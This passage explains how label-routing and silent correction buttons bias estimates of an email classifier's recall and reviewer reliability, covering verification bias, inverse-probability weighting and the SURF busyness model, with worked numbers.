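Suppose that 200 of 1,000 emails are about finance. The classifier labels 180 emails "finance", and 150 of those labels are right:

| | About finance | About something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "finance", sent to accounts | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Labelled something else, sent to other teams | 50 | 770 | 820 |

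The classifier's precision, the share of its "finance" labels that are right, is 150/180 = 0.83. Accounts sees all 180 of those emails, so the company can measure precision correctly if the accountants judge them correctly. The classifier's recall, the share of finance emails that it finds, is 150/200 = 0.75. To measure recall, the company needs to know about the 50 missed emails, which went to other teams. If those teams relabel only half of them, the company knows of 25 misses and calculates a recall of 150/175 = 0.86.

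| Share of missed emails that other teams notice | 0% | 25% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent recall | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The classifier therefore looks better when the other teams pay less attention. If HR stops relabelling stray emails, measured recall goes up although the classifier hasn't changed. Collecting more data doesn't help, because ten times as many emails would give the same 0.86.

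### The same gap in medicine and in court

Medical researchers know this problem as partial verification bias. Patients who test positive usually get a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, but few who test negative do. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values, the medical counterpart of precision, remain unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the examination. They become biased if doctors also consider other information about the patient. In the email system, precision would be biased if the accountants opened only the "finance" emails with odd subject lines.

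An early correction by Begg and Greenes takes the rate of disease among examined patients with a positive result and applies it to everyone with a positive result, then does the same for negatives. For the emails, it gives

recall = (180 × 0.833) / (180 × 0.833 + 820 × s),

where s is the share of the other 820 emails that are about finance. The true value of s is 50/820, or 6.1%, which gives 0.75. The company can estimate s only if somebody has properly checked a fair sample of those emails, and routing doesn't produce one. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, show how to carry out several such corrections for yes-or-no tests in the programming language R. Which one is suitable depends partly on why the results are missing.

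Computer scientists call a related difficulty the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person, so the known outcomes come from a selected group. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same obstacle at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether a loan officer or the model was right when the officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there was no record when the officer refused a loan that the model would have approved.

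Selection also affects the next version of the classifier. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on observed outcomes learns a narrower task than intended. A classifier trained on the accountants' decisions learns which emails are about finance among those already sent to accounts, not among all emails. Treating every other email as "not finance" creates a different problem. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) study medical data that counts untested patients as healthy, and warn that models trained on such labels can amplify the bias. In the email example, the 25 missed emails that nobody noticed would enter the training data as HR or IT messages and teach the classifier to repeat its mistakes.

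*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact results under two conditions. The first is that labels are missing at random, which means that among cases with the same recorded information, the chance of getting a label doesn't depend on what the label would be. This is doubtful for bail, because a judge sees things that nobody records. It holds for a routed mailbox, because the classifier's label, which the company records, is the only thing that determines who sees the email. The second condition is strict overlap, which means that every kind of case has a real chance of getting a label. Routing fails this condition completely, since an email labelled "HR" has no chance of reaching accounts.

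When many people make the decisions, their differences can provide some overlap, as when one judge releases a defendant whom another would have detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences, but finds that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are too strong. A single classifier that applies the same rule to every email doesn't provide this variation, though the company can change the rule.

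### What routed reviews can still establish

Without further assumptions, the company can only calculate limits on recall. The other teams have found 25 missed emails, and any number of the remaining 795 could also be misses. Recall is therefore between 150/970 = 0.15 and 150/175 = 0.86.

The same uncertainty affects a decision to replace the classifier. Suppose a new one would label 60 of the 820 other emails "finance" and otherwise agrees with the old one about which emails are finance. It would make 60 fewer mistakes if all 60 are about finance and 60 more if none are, so its error rate could be anywhere from 6 percentage points lower to 6 points higher. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives this range in general. The width of the range is proportional to the share of cases that the new system would accept and the old one rejected.

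Ben-Michael and colleagues also proved that a randomised trial can establish the difference between two systems that are both in use, even though some outcomes stay hidden in each. The same reasoning applies to two classifiers that each route a random half of the mail. Both halves contain about the same number of finance emails, so each additional one that reaches accounts is one fewer missed. Suppose each classifier handles 10,000 emails, and accounts confirms 1,500 finance emails from the first and 1,650 from the second. The second missed about 150 fewer, with a standard error of about 50, and its recall is about 10% higher in relative terms. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many emails either classifier missed, but it doesn't give the recall of either one, and it relies on the accountants being equally accurate on both halves.

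### What routing hides about the reviewers

Routing also makes it harder to learn how reliable each reviewer is. Suppose 20 of the 30 wrongly labelled emails in the accounts queue belong to HR and 10 to IT, and three of the five accountants review each email. Each accountant then sees, on average, 90 finance emails, 12 HR emails and 6 IT emails. The finance row of that accountant's confusion matrix has plenty of data, but the HR row has only about 12 emails. An error rate of 0.30 estimated from 12 emails would have a standard error of 0.13, even if the company knew every true label. If the classifier never mislabels a particular kind of email as finance, the row for that kind has no data.

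Those 12 emails are also unusual, because they are the HR messages that looked enough like finance for the classifier to mislabel them. The accountant in the earlier confusion matrix mistook 30% of HR messages for finance. If payroll questions make up 40% of HR mail, that 30% could be an average of 60% for payroll questions and 10% for everything else. If nearly all the HR messages in the accounts queue are about payroll, the accountant's estimated error rate will be close to 60%, and Dawid–Skene would apply that rate to all HR mail.

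Comparing reviewers with the classifier doesn't help much. Within the accounts queue, the classifier's label is always "finance", so agreement with it measures only how often a reviewer answers "finance". In Dawid–Skene, a constant label changes the odds of "finance" by the same factor for all emails in the queue, so it can't distinguish between them.

Although the classifier labels every team's mail, it can't be used to compare teams that are otherwise separate in the overlap graph, because it is effectively a different reviewer in each queue. Its accuracy within a queue is the precision of one label, which could be 83% for "finance" and 60% for "IT".

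Shared habits within a team are harder to notice, because the agreement they produce looks like accuracy. Suppose the company's guidelines assign payroll questions to HR, but everyone in accounts has always treated them as finance. If the 20 HR emails in the queue are all about payroll and the accountants make no other mistakes, they unanimously label 170 emails "finance" and 10 "IT". Dawid–Skene would rate every accountant as almost perfect, though their true accuracy is 160/180, or 89%. The classifier's precision would also appear to be 170/180 = 0.94 instead of 0.83, even though routing alone shouldn't affect that estimate. Asking more accountants wouldn't change any of these numbers, because they would all make the same errors.

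Kim and colleagues' method for unknown item types has the same weakness, since it treats a lopsided vote as a sign of expertise. For example, four teams of four reviewers vote on whether a payroll message is finance or HR. The accounts team votes 4 to 0 for "finance", the HR team votes 3 to 1 for "HR", and the other two teams split evenly. The method treats accounts as the matching group and gives the other teams' votes a weight of 1/√3, or about 0.58. "Finance" wins because its lead of 4 in accounts exceeds the weighted lead of 1.15 for "HR". Kim and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no group does worse than guessing on any type of item.

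Agreement between experts can nevertheless be useful where outcomes are missing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines expert agreement with observed outcomes for decisions such as screening calls to child-maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is known only if the screener takes up the case. In simulations with different assumptions about the biases that experts share, the approach did best in every scenario except the one the paper identifies as its failure mode. A company can't tell from one team's answers whether that failure mode applies to it. Having HR review some of the same emails would reveal the payroll habit, but someone would still have to decide which team was following the guidelines.

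### Sending a random share elsewhere

The repair is to give every email some chance of reaching every team. In the example, the company could pick 10% of the 820 other emails at random and have accounts check them as well. Those 82 emails contain 5 missed ones on average. Each had a probability of 0.1 of being in the sample, so each stands for 1/0.1 = 10 emails, and the estimate is 50 missed emails and a recall of 150/200 = 0.75. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If the company samples different emails at different rates, the rule is the same:

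estimated misses = sum of 1/(probability of sampling the email) over the missed emails found.

If the company pooled the 180 emails from the accounts queue with the 82 sampled ones without weighting them, it would calculate a recall of 0.97 from 150 correct labels and 5 misses, a worse estimate than the one it started with. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mistake for algorithms that find patients with a given condition in electronic health records. They simulated reviews of all the patients an algorithm had flagged and a random sample of the rest. Over 162 scenarios, ignoring the sampling overstated recall by 0.129 on average and understated accuracy by 0.216, but didn't affect precision. With the right weights, the bias in recall fell to about 0.005.

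Weighting can't replace the sample, because an email with no chance of reaching accounts would have a weight of 1/0, which is undefined. The 2018 paper on expert consistency makes a similar objection to standard corrections for selection bias, which assume that every case has a non-negligible chance of getting a label.

### How large the sample has to be

A sample of 82 emails gives an unbiased count of the misses but a noisy estimate of recall. Finding 3 missed emails instead of 5 would raise the estimate to 0.83, and finding 7 would lower it to 0.68. Following Tang and colleagues, the standard error of recall is approximately

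(a / (a + F)²) × R × √((1 − m/R) × s(1 − s)/m),

where a is the number of finance emails the classifier found (150), F the number it missed (50), R the number of other emails (820), m the number sampled, and s = F/R. For three sample sizes, this gives:

| Emails sampled | Missed emails found, on average | Standard error of recall | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (10%) | 5 | 0.077 | 0.57 to 0.87 |
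| 205 (25%) | 12.5 | 0.045 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| 410 (50%) | 25 | 0.026 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

The interval for the 10% sample includes 0.86, the biased figure that the sample was meant to correct. The interval is narrow enough to rule out a recall of 0.95, but too wide for comparing two months or two similar classifiers. The company could lower the standard error to 0.024 without sampling a larger share, by continuing to sample 10% until it has ten times as many emails. That only makes sense if the classifier and the mix of mail stay much the same in the meantime.

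Small samples are least informative about rare misses. If the classifier had missed only 5 finance emails instead of 50, a 10% sample would contain none of them about 59% of the time. Tang and colleagues give an exact upper limit on the total number of misses when a sample contains none. For a sample of 82 emails out of 820, the limit is 34, so recall could still be as low as 0.82.

Their estimates on real data were similarly noisy. At Duke University's health system, reviewers read the charts of 3,336 breast cancer patients, so Tang and colleagues could compare estimates from small samples with the true figures. An algorithm based mainly on diagnosis and procedure codes found 63% of the cancers that returned within three years. Tang and colleagues then repeatedly simulated reviewing only the flagged patients and 125 random others. Each sample contained about two of the 40 missed cases, and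 95% of the recall estimates fell between 0.45 and 0.87. For recurrence within five years, with 175 reviews and about six missed cases per sample, the range was 0.56 to 0.85 around a true value of 0.68.

Inverse-probability weights make it possible to sample more heavily from emails to which the classifier assigned a higher probability of being about finance, but the gain depends on how well those probabilities predict the classifier's misses. In the simulations, adjusting the sampling after a pilot round shortened the intervals by only about 4%, even when the signal was strong. On the Duke data it brought no consistent improvement, and even a perfectly chosen allocation would have reduced the variance by a factor of only 1.08 to 1.24. A plain random sample is easier to run and loses little precision in such cases.

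The sample must stay random once people start working through it. If reviewers skip emails that are obviously irrelevant, the ones they check will contain too many misses, and the estimate of recall will be too low. Tang and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem, in which patients with the disease had 1.2 times the odds of a chart review in the second round of sampling. Even this biased recall downwards and made the intervals less reliable.

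### Mistakes by the people who check

Tang and colleagues assume that chart reviewers are always right, but accountants make mistakes. Their errors matter more in the sample than in their own queue because almost none of the sampled emails are about finance. Suppose an accountant recognises 90% of finance emails and wrongly claims 5% of the others. Among the 82 sampled emails, the accountant finds on average 4.5 of the 5 real misses but also claims about 3.9 of the other 77. Each claim counts as ten missed emails, so the estimate is about 84 missed emails and a recall of 0.64. A larger sample would reduce the random variation in these estimates but not the bias from the accountant's errors.

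Only about eight claimed emails need to be checked again. Somebody from the team that first received each email can confirm or reject the claim, ideally without knowing who made it. This removes most of the false alarms and exposes any payroll habit, because HR will dispute those emails. It doesn't recover the finance emails that the first accountant overlooked, but those are only one in ten.

The sampled emails also help estimate the reviewers' reliability. Accountants see some ordinary HR and IT messages, which adds data to the sparse rows of their confusion matrices, and different teams review some of the same items. In the HR row, an email that accounts saw only because of the 10% sample should count ten times as much as one from its own queue. Otherwise the unusual messages that the classifier mislabeled would still dominate the estimate.

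## When silence may mean agreement or no review

Sending an email to the right team helps only if someone there checks its label. A correction button records only disagreement, so an unchanged label doesn't show whether anyone checked it. An accountant who reads an email labelled "finance" and agrees with the label leaves it alone, but so does a colleague who is too busy to look or has left the company.

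A reviewer's busyness, ε, is the probability that the reviewer leaves the classifier's label unchanged without judging it. If a company counts every silence as agreement, it treats reviewers who never judged the label as having endorsed it.

### What the number of corrections reveals

Suppose Ivy receives 1,000 emails and corrects 60 labels. If she judges every email, and judges correctly, the classifier made 60 mistakes. If her busyness is 0.8, she judged only a fifth of the emails, and the classifier made about 300. For a reviewer who is always right when she does look,

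share of labels corrected = (1 − ε) × share of labels that are wrong,

and a single correction rate can't determine both quantities on the right. This is the difficulty with one reviewer per item, the setting of the 2019 paper by Lockhart and colleagues, whose simulated users always responded.

When two people review the same emails, the overlap between their corrections helps us estimate how many mistakes each missed. Suppose Jon also receives the 1,000 emails and corrects 40 labels, 24 of which Ivy corrected too. Ivy caught 24 of Jon's 40, or 60%. If the two act independently and never change a correct label, she probably caught about 60% of all the classifier's mistakes, so her 60 corrections imply about 100 mistakes. Her busyness is then 0.4 and Jon's is 0.6. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next.

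The estimate is too low if some mistakes are easier to notice than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 mistakes are obvious and 50 are subtle, and each reviewer corrects 80% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. On average, each then corrects 55 labels and both correct the same 36.5, so the estimate is only 83 mistakes. Detection rates differed this much in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. People caught 82% of the wrong values that contained a slip such as a swapped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the annotation rules.

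### The busy reviewer in SURF

SURF (Selective Use of useR Feedback), which Lockhart and colleagues proposed in 2020, extends the Dawid–Skene procedure by estimating each reviewer's busyness along with their confusion matrix. It assumes that a reviewer returns the classifier's label with probability ε, regardless of the item. Otherwise the reviewer judges the item and gives a label according to their confusion matrix, and this label may also match the classifier's. SURF treats the classifier as one more reviewer, with a busyness of 0.

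If the true label is t and the classifier's label is c, then

P(leaves c standing | t) = ε + (1 − ε) × π(t, c),

P(changes it to y | t) = (1 − ε) × π(t, y), for any label y other than c.

Lockhart and colleagues omit the factor (1 − ε) from the second formula. This doesn't affect the estimated labels, because the factor is the same for every possible true label and cancels when SURF rescales the label probabilities to add up to 1.

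Take two labels and reviewers with an accuracy of 0.9. If ε is 0.1, a reviewer stays silent with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 when the classifier is right and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 when it is wrong. Three silences therefore favour the classifier's label by (0.91/0.19)³, or about 110 to 1. If ε is 0.8, the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.82, and three silences favour it by only 1.7 to 1. The table gives the odds in favour of the classifier's label from the reviewers' behaviour alone:

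| Busyness (ε) | One silence | Three silences | Two silences and a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 729 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 110 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.16 |

A correction is 9-to-1 evidence against the classifier whatever the value of ε, the probability that a reviewer is too busy to judge the item, because only reviewers who have judged the item make corrections. In a majority vote, two silences always outvote one correction. But according to the formulas, the correction should outweigh two silences once ε exceeds 0.23, and at ε = 0.8 it takes 13 silences to outweigh one correction.

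The classifier's accuracy also matters. If it is right on 90% of emails, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of its label. One correction brings the odds back to even, and any silence then tips them back towards the classifier's label.

When reviewers are often too busy to judge labels, counting silence as a vote for the classifier's label hides most of the classifier's mistakes. With ε = 0.8, each reviewer in the example corrects a wrong label with probability 0.18. If five reviewers see each email, 63% of the mistakes get at least one correction. A majority vote that includes the classifier's label and settles ties by a coin toss would fix only about 2% of them. No method could fix every mistake, though, because on 33% of emails none of the five reviewers judges the label.

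### Estimating how busy each reviewer is

A reviewer who leaves many labels unchanged may simply agree with a good classifier, so SURF takes into account which labels they left. If other people's corrections suggest that one of those labels is wrong, the reviewer probably didn't look at it.

Let pᵢ be the current estimate of the probability that the classifier's label on item i is right. SURF assumes that a reviewer who judges the item agrees with the classifier with exactly this probability. Each item then contributes one factor to the likelihood of ε:

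- ε + (1 − ε) × pᵢ if the reviewer left the label standing;
- (1 − ε) × (1 − pᵢ) if the reviewer changed it.

SURF multiplies these factors over all the items the reviewer received and picks the ε that gives the largest product. When pᵢ is close to 1, a silence has a factor of about 1 whatever ε is, so it barely affects the estimate of ε. When pᵢ is close to 0, a silence has a factor of about ε. If a reviewer received 200 emails, 40 of them almost certainly mislabeled, and corrected 10 of those 40 and nothing else, the estimate is 30/40 = 0.75.

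The full procedure is the Dawid–Skene loop with three additions:

1. Before the first round, set each reviewer's busyness to the share of items on which they matched the classifier.
2. In every round, adjust the estimated confusion matrices for busyness with the formulas above before calculating the label probabilities.
3. At the end of every round, choose a new ε for each reviewer.

The starting values can be far off. If the classifier is right 75% of the time, a perfect reviewer who judges everything starts with a busyness of 0.75, which later rounds have to lower.

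The printed procedure also takes a shortcut, because it counts a silence as a full label when it estimates the reviewer's confusion matrix. A full expectation-maximisation treatment would count each silence in proportion to the probability that the reviewer had looked:

P(looked | silence, t) = (1 − ε)π(t, c) / (ε + (1 − ε)π(t, c)).

For a reviewer with accuracy 0.9 and busyness 0.5, a silence would count as 0.47 of a label if the classifier is right and 0.09 if it is wrong. Without these weights, busy reviewers appear to make the classifier's mistakes.

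SURF also assumes that a reviewer who looks at an item will agree with the classifier exactly when it is right, which causes another difficulty. Suppose the classifier labels payroll questions as finance, and an accountant who reads every email believes this is correct. If reviewers in HR correct those labels, SURF will treat the accountant's silence as a sign that he was too busy to look. If only accountants with the same belief see the emails, nobody corrects the labels, and SURF has no evidence that the classifier is wrong.

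Recommendation systems face the same ambiguity when someone hasn't clicked on a song or a restaurant. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) treats whether a user has come across an item as a hidden variable. The method alternates between estimating people's tastes and estimating what they have seen. If a Radiohead fan has never played one of the band's songs, the fan probably hasn't come across it, so the method gives the missing click little weight.

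This method matched or beat the standard one on data about music, scientific papers, bookmarks and visits to venues. Adding information about exposure, such as a restaurant's location, improved the results further. A company could similarly let busyness depend on leave calendars and workloads, instead of estimating one number for each reviewer from corrections alone.

### What happened in the simulation

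In their simulation with 1,000 digit images, Lockhart and colleagues drew 5, 10 or all 15 users at random for each image. They tested every combination of classifier and user error rates, with each rate set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Within a run, all users had the same error rate and the same busyness. Lockhart and colleagues repeated each setting ten times and measured how many of the 1,000 labels each method recovered.

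The eight rival methods included majority vote, Dawid–Skene and GLAD. All of them received a silence as if it were a vote for the classifier's label. With five users per image and error rates of 0.25 for both users and classifier, the results were:

| Busyness (ε) | SURF | Dawid–Skene | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.957 |
| 0.2 | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.920 |
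| 0.3 | 0.985 | 0.920 | 0.880 |

At ε = 0.3, Dawid–Skene left about 80 of every 1,000 labels wrong, and SURF left about 15. The difference was larger when the classifier was poor, because silence then more often counts as agreement with a wrong label. SURF scored 0.998, Dawid–Skene 0.761 and GLAD 0.478 when ε was 0.3, each image had ten users, the classifier was wrong 75% of the time and the users were wrong half the time.

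Scores this high from such poor users depend on the kind of mistakes the users make. Lockhart and colleagues call the error pattern a "pairwise flipper", which suggests that a user confuses each digit with one particular other digit. A user might often call a 7 a 1, for instance, but never a 4. Once a method has learned this habit, even the user's wrong answers are informative. Real reviewers' errors may be less regular.

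None of the eight methods simply ignored silences, the obvious alternative to counting them as votes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of SURF's advantage comes from estimating busyness and how much from no longer counting every silence as a vote. Ignoring silences is nearly right when ε is close to 1 but wastes information when ε is close to 0.

### Whether SURF copes with few reviewers

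Lockhart and colleagues conclude that SURF is resilient to changes in M. Their appendix results support this when users are mostly right. With both error rates at 0.25 and ε = 0.3, the score was 0.985 at M = 5, 0.999 at M = 10 and 1.0 at M = 15.

With both error rates at 0.75, accuracy depended heavily on the number of reviewers, M. At ε = 0.4, accuracy was 0.399 with M = 5 and 0.951 with M = 15. At ε = 0.5, it was 0.311, 0.774 and 0.947 for the three values of M. Busyness reduces the number of real judgements per item to M × (1 − ε), which at ε = 0.5 is 2.5 for M = 5 and 7.5 for M = 15. With only 2.5 judgements per item, most of them wrong, and a classifier that is also mostly wrong, SURF did little better than the classifier's accuracy of 0.25.

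When the classifier was good and the users were poor, more reviewers could make SURF worse. With a classifier error rate of 0.25, a user error rate of 0.75 and no busyness, its accuracy fell from 1.0 at M = 5 to 0.576 at M = 15. Simply keeping the classifier's labels would have scored about 0.75, and Dawid–Skene scored 1.0 at both values of M. The decline also appeared at low levels of busyness:

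| Busyness (ε) | SURF, M = 5 | SURF, M = 10 | SURF, M = 15 | Dawid–Skene, M = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.827 | 0.618 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.989 | 0.950 | 0.740 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.948 | 0.988 | 0.826 | 0.944 |

At M = 15, SURF did better as users got busier, reaching 0.999 at ε = 0.5. More missing feedback shouldn't help, so the weaker results with less busy users probably come from the method rather than the data. Results also varied widely between runs (0.74 ± 0.22 at ε = 0.2), which would happen if the loop sometimes converged to a bad solution.

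Lockhart and colleagues suggest that a bad estimate of busyness may cause the poor performance in this setting. The estimate may be bad because of its starting value, which should be the share of items on which a reviewer matched the classifier. The divisor should therefore be the number of items the reviewer saw, N × M / K, but the printed formula uses N/M. At M = 15 the divisor is then 67 instead of 1,000, so a reviewer who matched the classifier on 200 items would start with a busyness of 3, even though a probability can't exceed 1. This may only be a misprint. If the code contained the same error, it would also have affected the settings in which SURF did well, so it can't be the whole explanation.

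An organiser who uses SURF should therefore also run Dawid–Skene and check both against some trusted labels. A large disagreement between the two methods is a warning sign, especially if there are many reviewers and they are unreliable.

The simulation covers only part of what a company would meet:

- M was never below 5, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with two or three reviewers, let alone one.
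- Each user received at least 333 items on average, which is a lot of evidence about one person.
- All users in a run had the same error rate and busyness. SURF estimated busyness separately for each user, but never had to tell a diligent reviewer from an absent one.
- The users who saw an item were a random subset of the pool, not a team chosen by the classifier's label.
- SURF used only the labels and never looked at the images. In a real mailbox, the text could help to show that a label is doubtful even if nobody corrected it.

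Lockhart and colleagues also didn't retrain a classifier on the recovered labels, so the scores measure the labels alone.

### When silence depends on the email

SURF assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to be busy on every item. Statisticians distinguish several kinds of missing data, and this is the simplest. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (2023) applies the same distinctions to people who don't answer requests for labels. If an accountant skips one email in five regardless of its content, the reviews are missing completely at random. If the accountant skips more emails on Fridays and the company records the day, the reviews are missing at random, and the company can estimate separately how often the accountant is busy on Fridays. If the chance of a review depends on something nobody records, the reviews are missing not at random.

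With a correction button, a missing review looks the same as an agreement, whereas most incomplete datasets at least show which entries are blank.

People may also stay silent because an item is hard. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, note that an annotator may decline to label an ambiguous case. They let the probability of a response vary with the item's features, so a refusal can be informative in their model. A reviewer who can't decide will leave the classifier's label standing, as a busy one would, though for a different reason.

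Using a single ε for all emails then overstates how strongly silence supports the classifier's label on hard emails. Suppose reviewers have an accuracy of 0.9, and a busyness of 0.2 on four fifths of emails and 0.8 on the remaining fifth, which are hard. Their average busyness is 0.32. With that average, three silences on a hard email appear to favour the classifier's label by 14 to 1, but the correct ratio is 1.7 to 1. The classifier is also most likely to be wrong on hard emails.

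Reviewers may also be busy at the same time. Suppose the whole accounts team ignores its labels on 20% of days, perhaps at the end of the month, and judges every email on the other days. Each accountant has a busyness of 0.2, and if they were busy independently, three silences would favour the label by about 35 to 1. Because they are all busy on the same days, the odds are only 3.9 to 1. Adding reviewers hardly helps, since a fourth accountant wouldn't look on those days either. If the company knows when the team is busy, it can treat silence on those days as no evidence.

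The hardest case is when people respond because of what the company wants to measure. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studies the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below chatbot answers, which dissatisfied users press more often than satisfied ones. Suppose 1,000 answers receive 40 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. If 10% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, 40% of the answers were good. If 5% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users respond, 80% were good. Both possibilities produce the same counts, so more data of this kind wouldn't settle which is right.

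Morandi and Viswanathan simulated such feedback on a public dataset in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had scored every answer. By those scores, 62% of the answers were good. The raw feedback gave an estimate of 26%, and weighting each topic by its response rate raised it only to 38%. Statistical models with vague assumptions about how often people respond were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. A model with more specific assumptions, that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, gave 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

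The improvement came from outside knowledge of response rates, which was unusually accurate in the simulation. Satisfied users responded at rates between 2% and 12%, averaging 7%, and the model's assumption was also centred on 7%. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that an operator can find the necessary rates on any feedback dashboard, but a dashboard only counts the thumbs ratings users give. Measuring the share of satisfied users who respond also requires asking silent users whether they were satisfied.

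With a correction button, silence is slightly easier to interpret if several people review the same email, because the overlap in their corrections gives some information about how busy they are. But if reviewers are more likely to open an email with an obviously wrong label, they catch and miss the same mistakes, and the overlap makes them look more attentive than they are.

### A button for agreement

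The most direct remedy is to let reviewers confirm a label as well as correct it. Each review is then a confirmation, a correction or a blank, and Dawid–Skene can leave out the blanks as it does other missing labels.

An optional button still leaves a bias if people who disagree have more reason to respond. Suppose the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 emails correctly, and the one reviewer corrects all 100 mistakes but confirms only 30% of the correct labels. The company receives 270 confirmations and 100 corrections, and from these responses alone it would estimate the classifier's accuracy at 73% instead of 90%. Counting the blanks as agreement would give the correct accuracy here, but only because the reviewer corrected every mistake.

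Optional responses also give more influence to people who respond often. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) warns that this can lower accuracy when people differ in both how often they respond and how reliable they are. For example, if the most active person in a support team is careless, a majority vote will contain many of that person's mistakes.

Requiring people to click a button removes the blanks but doesn't ensure that they review each item carefully. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment had to mark every suggested value as correct or incorrect, and they still got only about two thirds of the judgements right. Requiring people to type the right value made them miss more errors but also change fewer correct suggestions, so overall accuracy didn't suffer (68% with the requirement and 66% without). A company that mainly wants to find the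 classifier's mistakes should still make disagreeing as quick as agreeing, and ask for the right label in a separate step.

How the screen presents the classifier's label also matters. In Schroeder and colleagues' study of themes in quotations, all five annotators agreed fully on 8% of quotations without assistance and on 38% when the interface had already highlighted a language model's suggestions. Accepting a pre-filled label takes no effort. Asking reviewers for their own label before showing the classifier's avoids this but gives them more work.

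Default acceptance also distorts estimates of how divided reviewers are. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) models annotators of ambiguous images as sometimes accepting a proposed label by default, and corrects the resulting distribution of labels. With SURF's definition of busyness, the correction is simple. If a share s of reviewers leave "complaint" standing, the share who would choose it when they judge the email is

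(s − ε) / (1 − ε).

If 80% of reviewers leave the label unchanged and ε is 0.5, 60% of those who judge the email would call it a complaint. With five reviewers, the observed share is very uncertain, and dividing by 1 − ε increases that uncertainty, so this correction is more useful for a whole category of emails than for a single email.

### A log of what people opened

A viewing log requires no extra work from reviewers. If a reviewer didn't open an email, the company can set ε to 1 for that reviewer and email, so the silence doesn't count as evidence. For opened emails, it can estimate a smaller ε. If a reviewer opens 60% of emails and judges the label on 80% of those, the busyness is 0.52 across all emails and 0.2 for opened emails.

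Gmail's Priority Inbox, which ranks messages by importance, uses a rough version of this idea. Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater explain in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* that the system learns from whether people open, reply to or re-mark a message. It counts an ignored message as unimportant only if the user had an opportunity to see it. It also waits a minimum time, less than a day, before inferring whether a message was important, and disregards actions taken after a cutoff of some days.

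A company with a correction button needs a similar waiting period, because the lack of a correction on an email that arrived ten minutes ago isn't evidence that the recipient agrees with its label. Aberdeen and colleagues also give manual corrections more weight in training. They value corrections as people's real opinions of a message's importance, but call them biased because people mostly make them when the classifier is wrong.

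Opening a message isn't the same as judging its label, though. A preview pane may mark an email as opened when nobody has read it, and a reviewer may read the whole message to answer it without noticing the label. Time on screen doesn't settle the matter either. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on the suggestions they judged correctly and 55 seconds on those they misjudged. (People who spent more time on the whole task did miss fewer errors, once the analysis controlled for other differences between them.)

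Even detailed records of activity can mislead. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze, clicks, typing and heart activity of 36 people who worked on programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants readily noticed faulty code from the agent when a test failed in front of them. When a defect produced no visible failure, they often missed it while feeling highly confident, sometimes after generic checks that couldn't have revealed it. By analogy, although a log can show that a reviewer did nothing, activity in the log doesn't show that the reviewer considered the label.

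### Planted mistakes and follow-up questions

The company can plant wrong labels to measure how often they go uncorrected. For a yes-or-no label, a reviewer with busyness ε and accuracy p corrects a share (1 − ε)p of the wrong labels and (1 − ε)(1 − p) of the right ones, and these shares add up to 1 − ε. If a reviewer corrects 45% of planted wrong labels and 5% of labels known to be right, the busyness is 0.5 and the accuracy is 0.9. This calculation works even with one reviewer per item.

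*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used items with known answers to check a human annotator who was looking for wrong labels in image collections. The annotator never called a right label wrong, but called 29% of the wrong ones correct. With these rates, the paper corrects the observed share of wrong labels as follows:

true share = (observed share − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c),

where f_w is the share of right labels that the annotator calls wrong and f_c is the share of wrong labels that the annotator calls correct. If this annotator called 10% of labels wrong, the corrected figure would be 14%. The 29% comes from only 14 wrong labels, however. A 95% interval for it runs from about 8% to 58%, which puts the corrected figure anywhere between 11% and 24%.

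In a working mailbox, a message deliberately mislabelled to test reviewers may reach the wrong person or wait too long for an answer. Old messages that somebody has already dealt with are safer to use, provided that reviewers can't recognise them.

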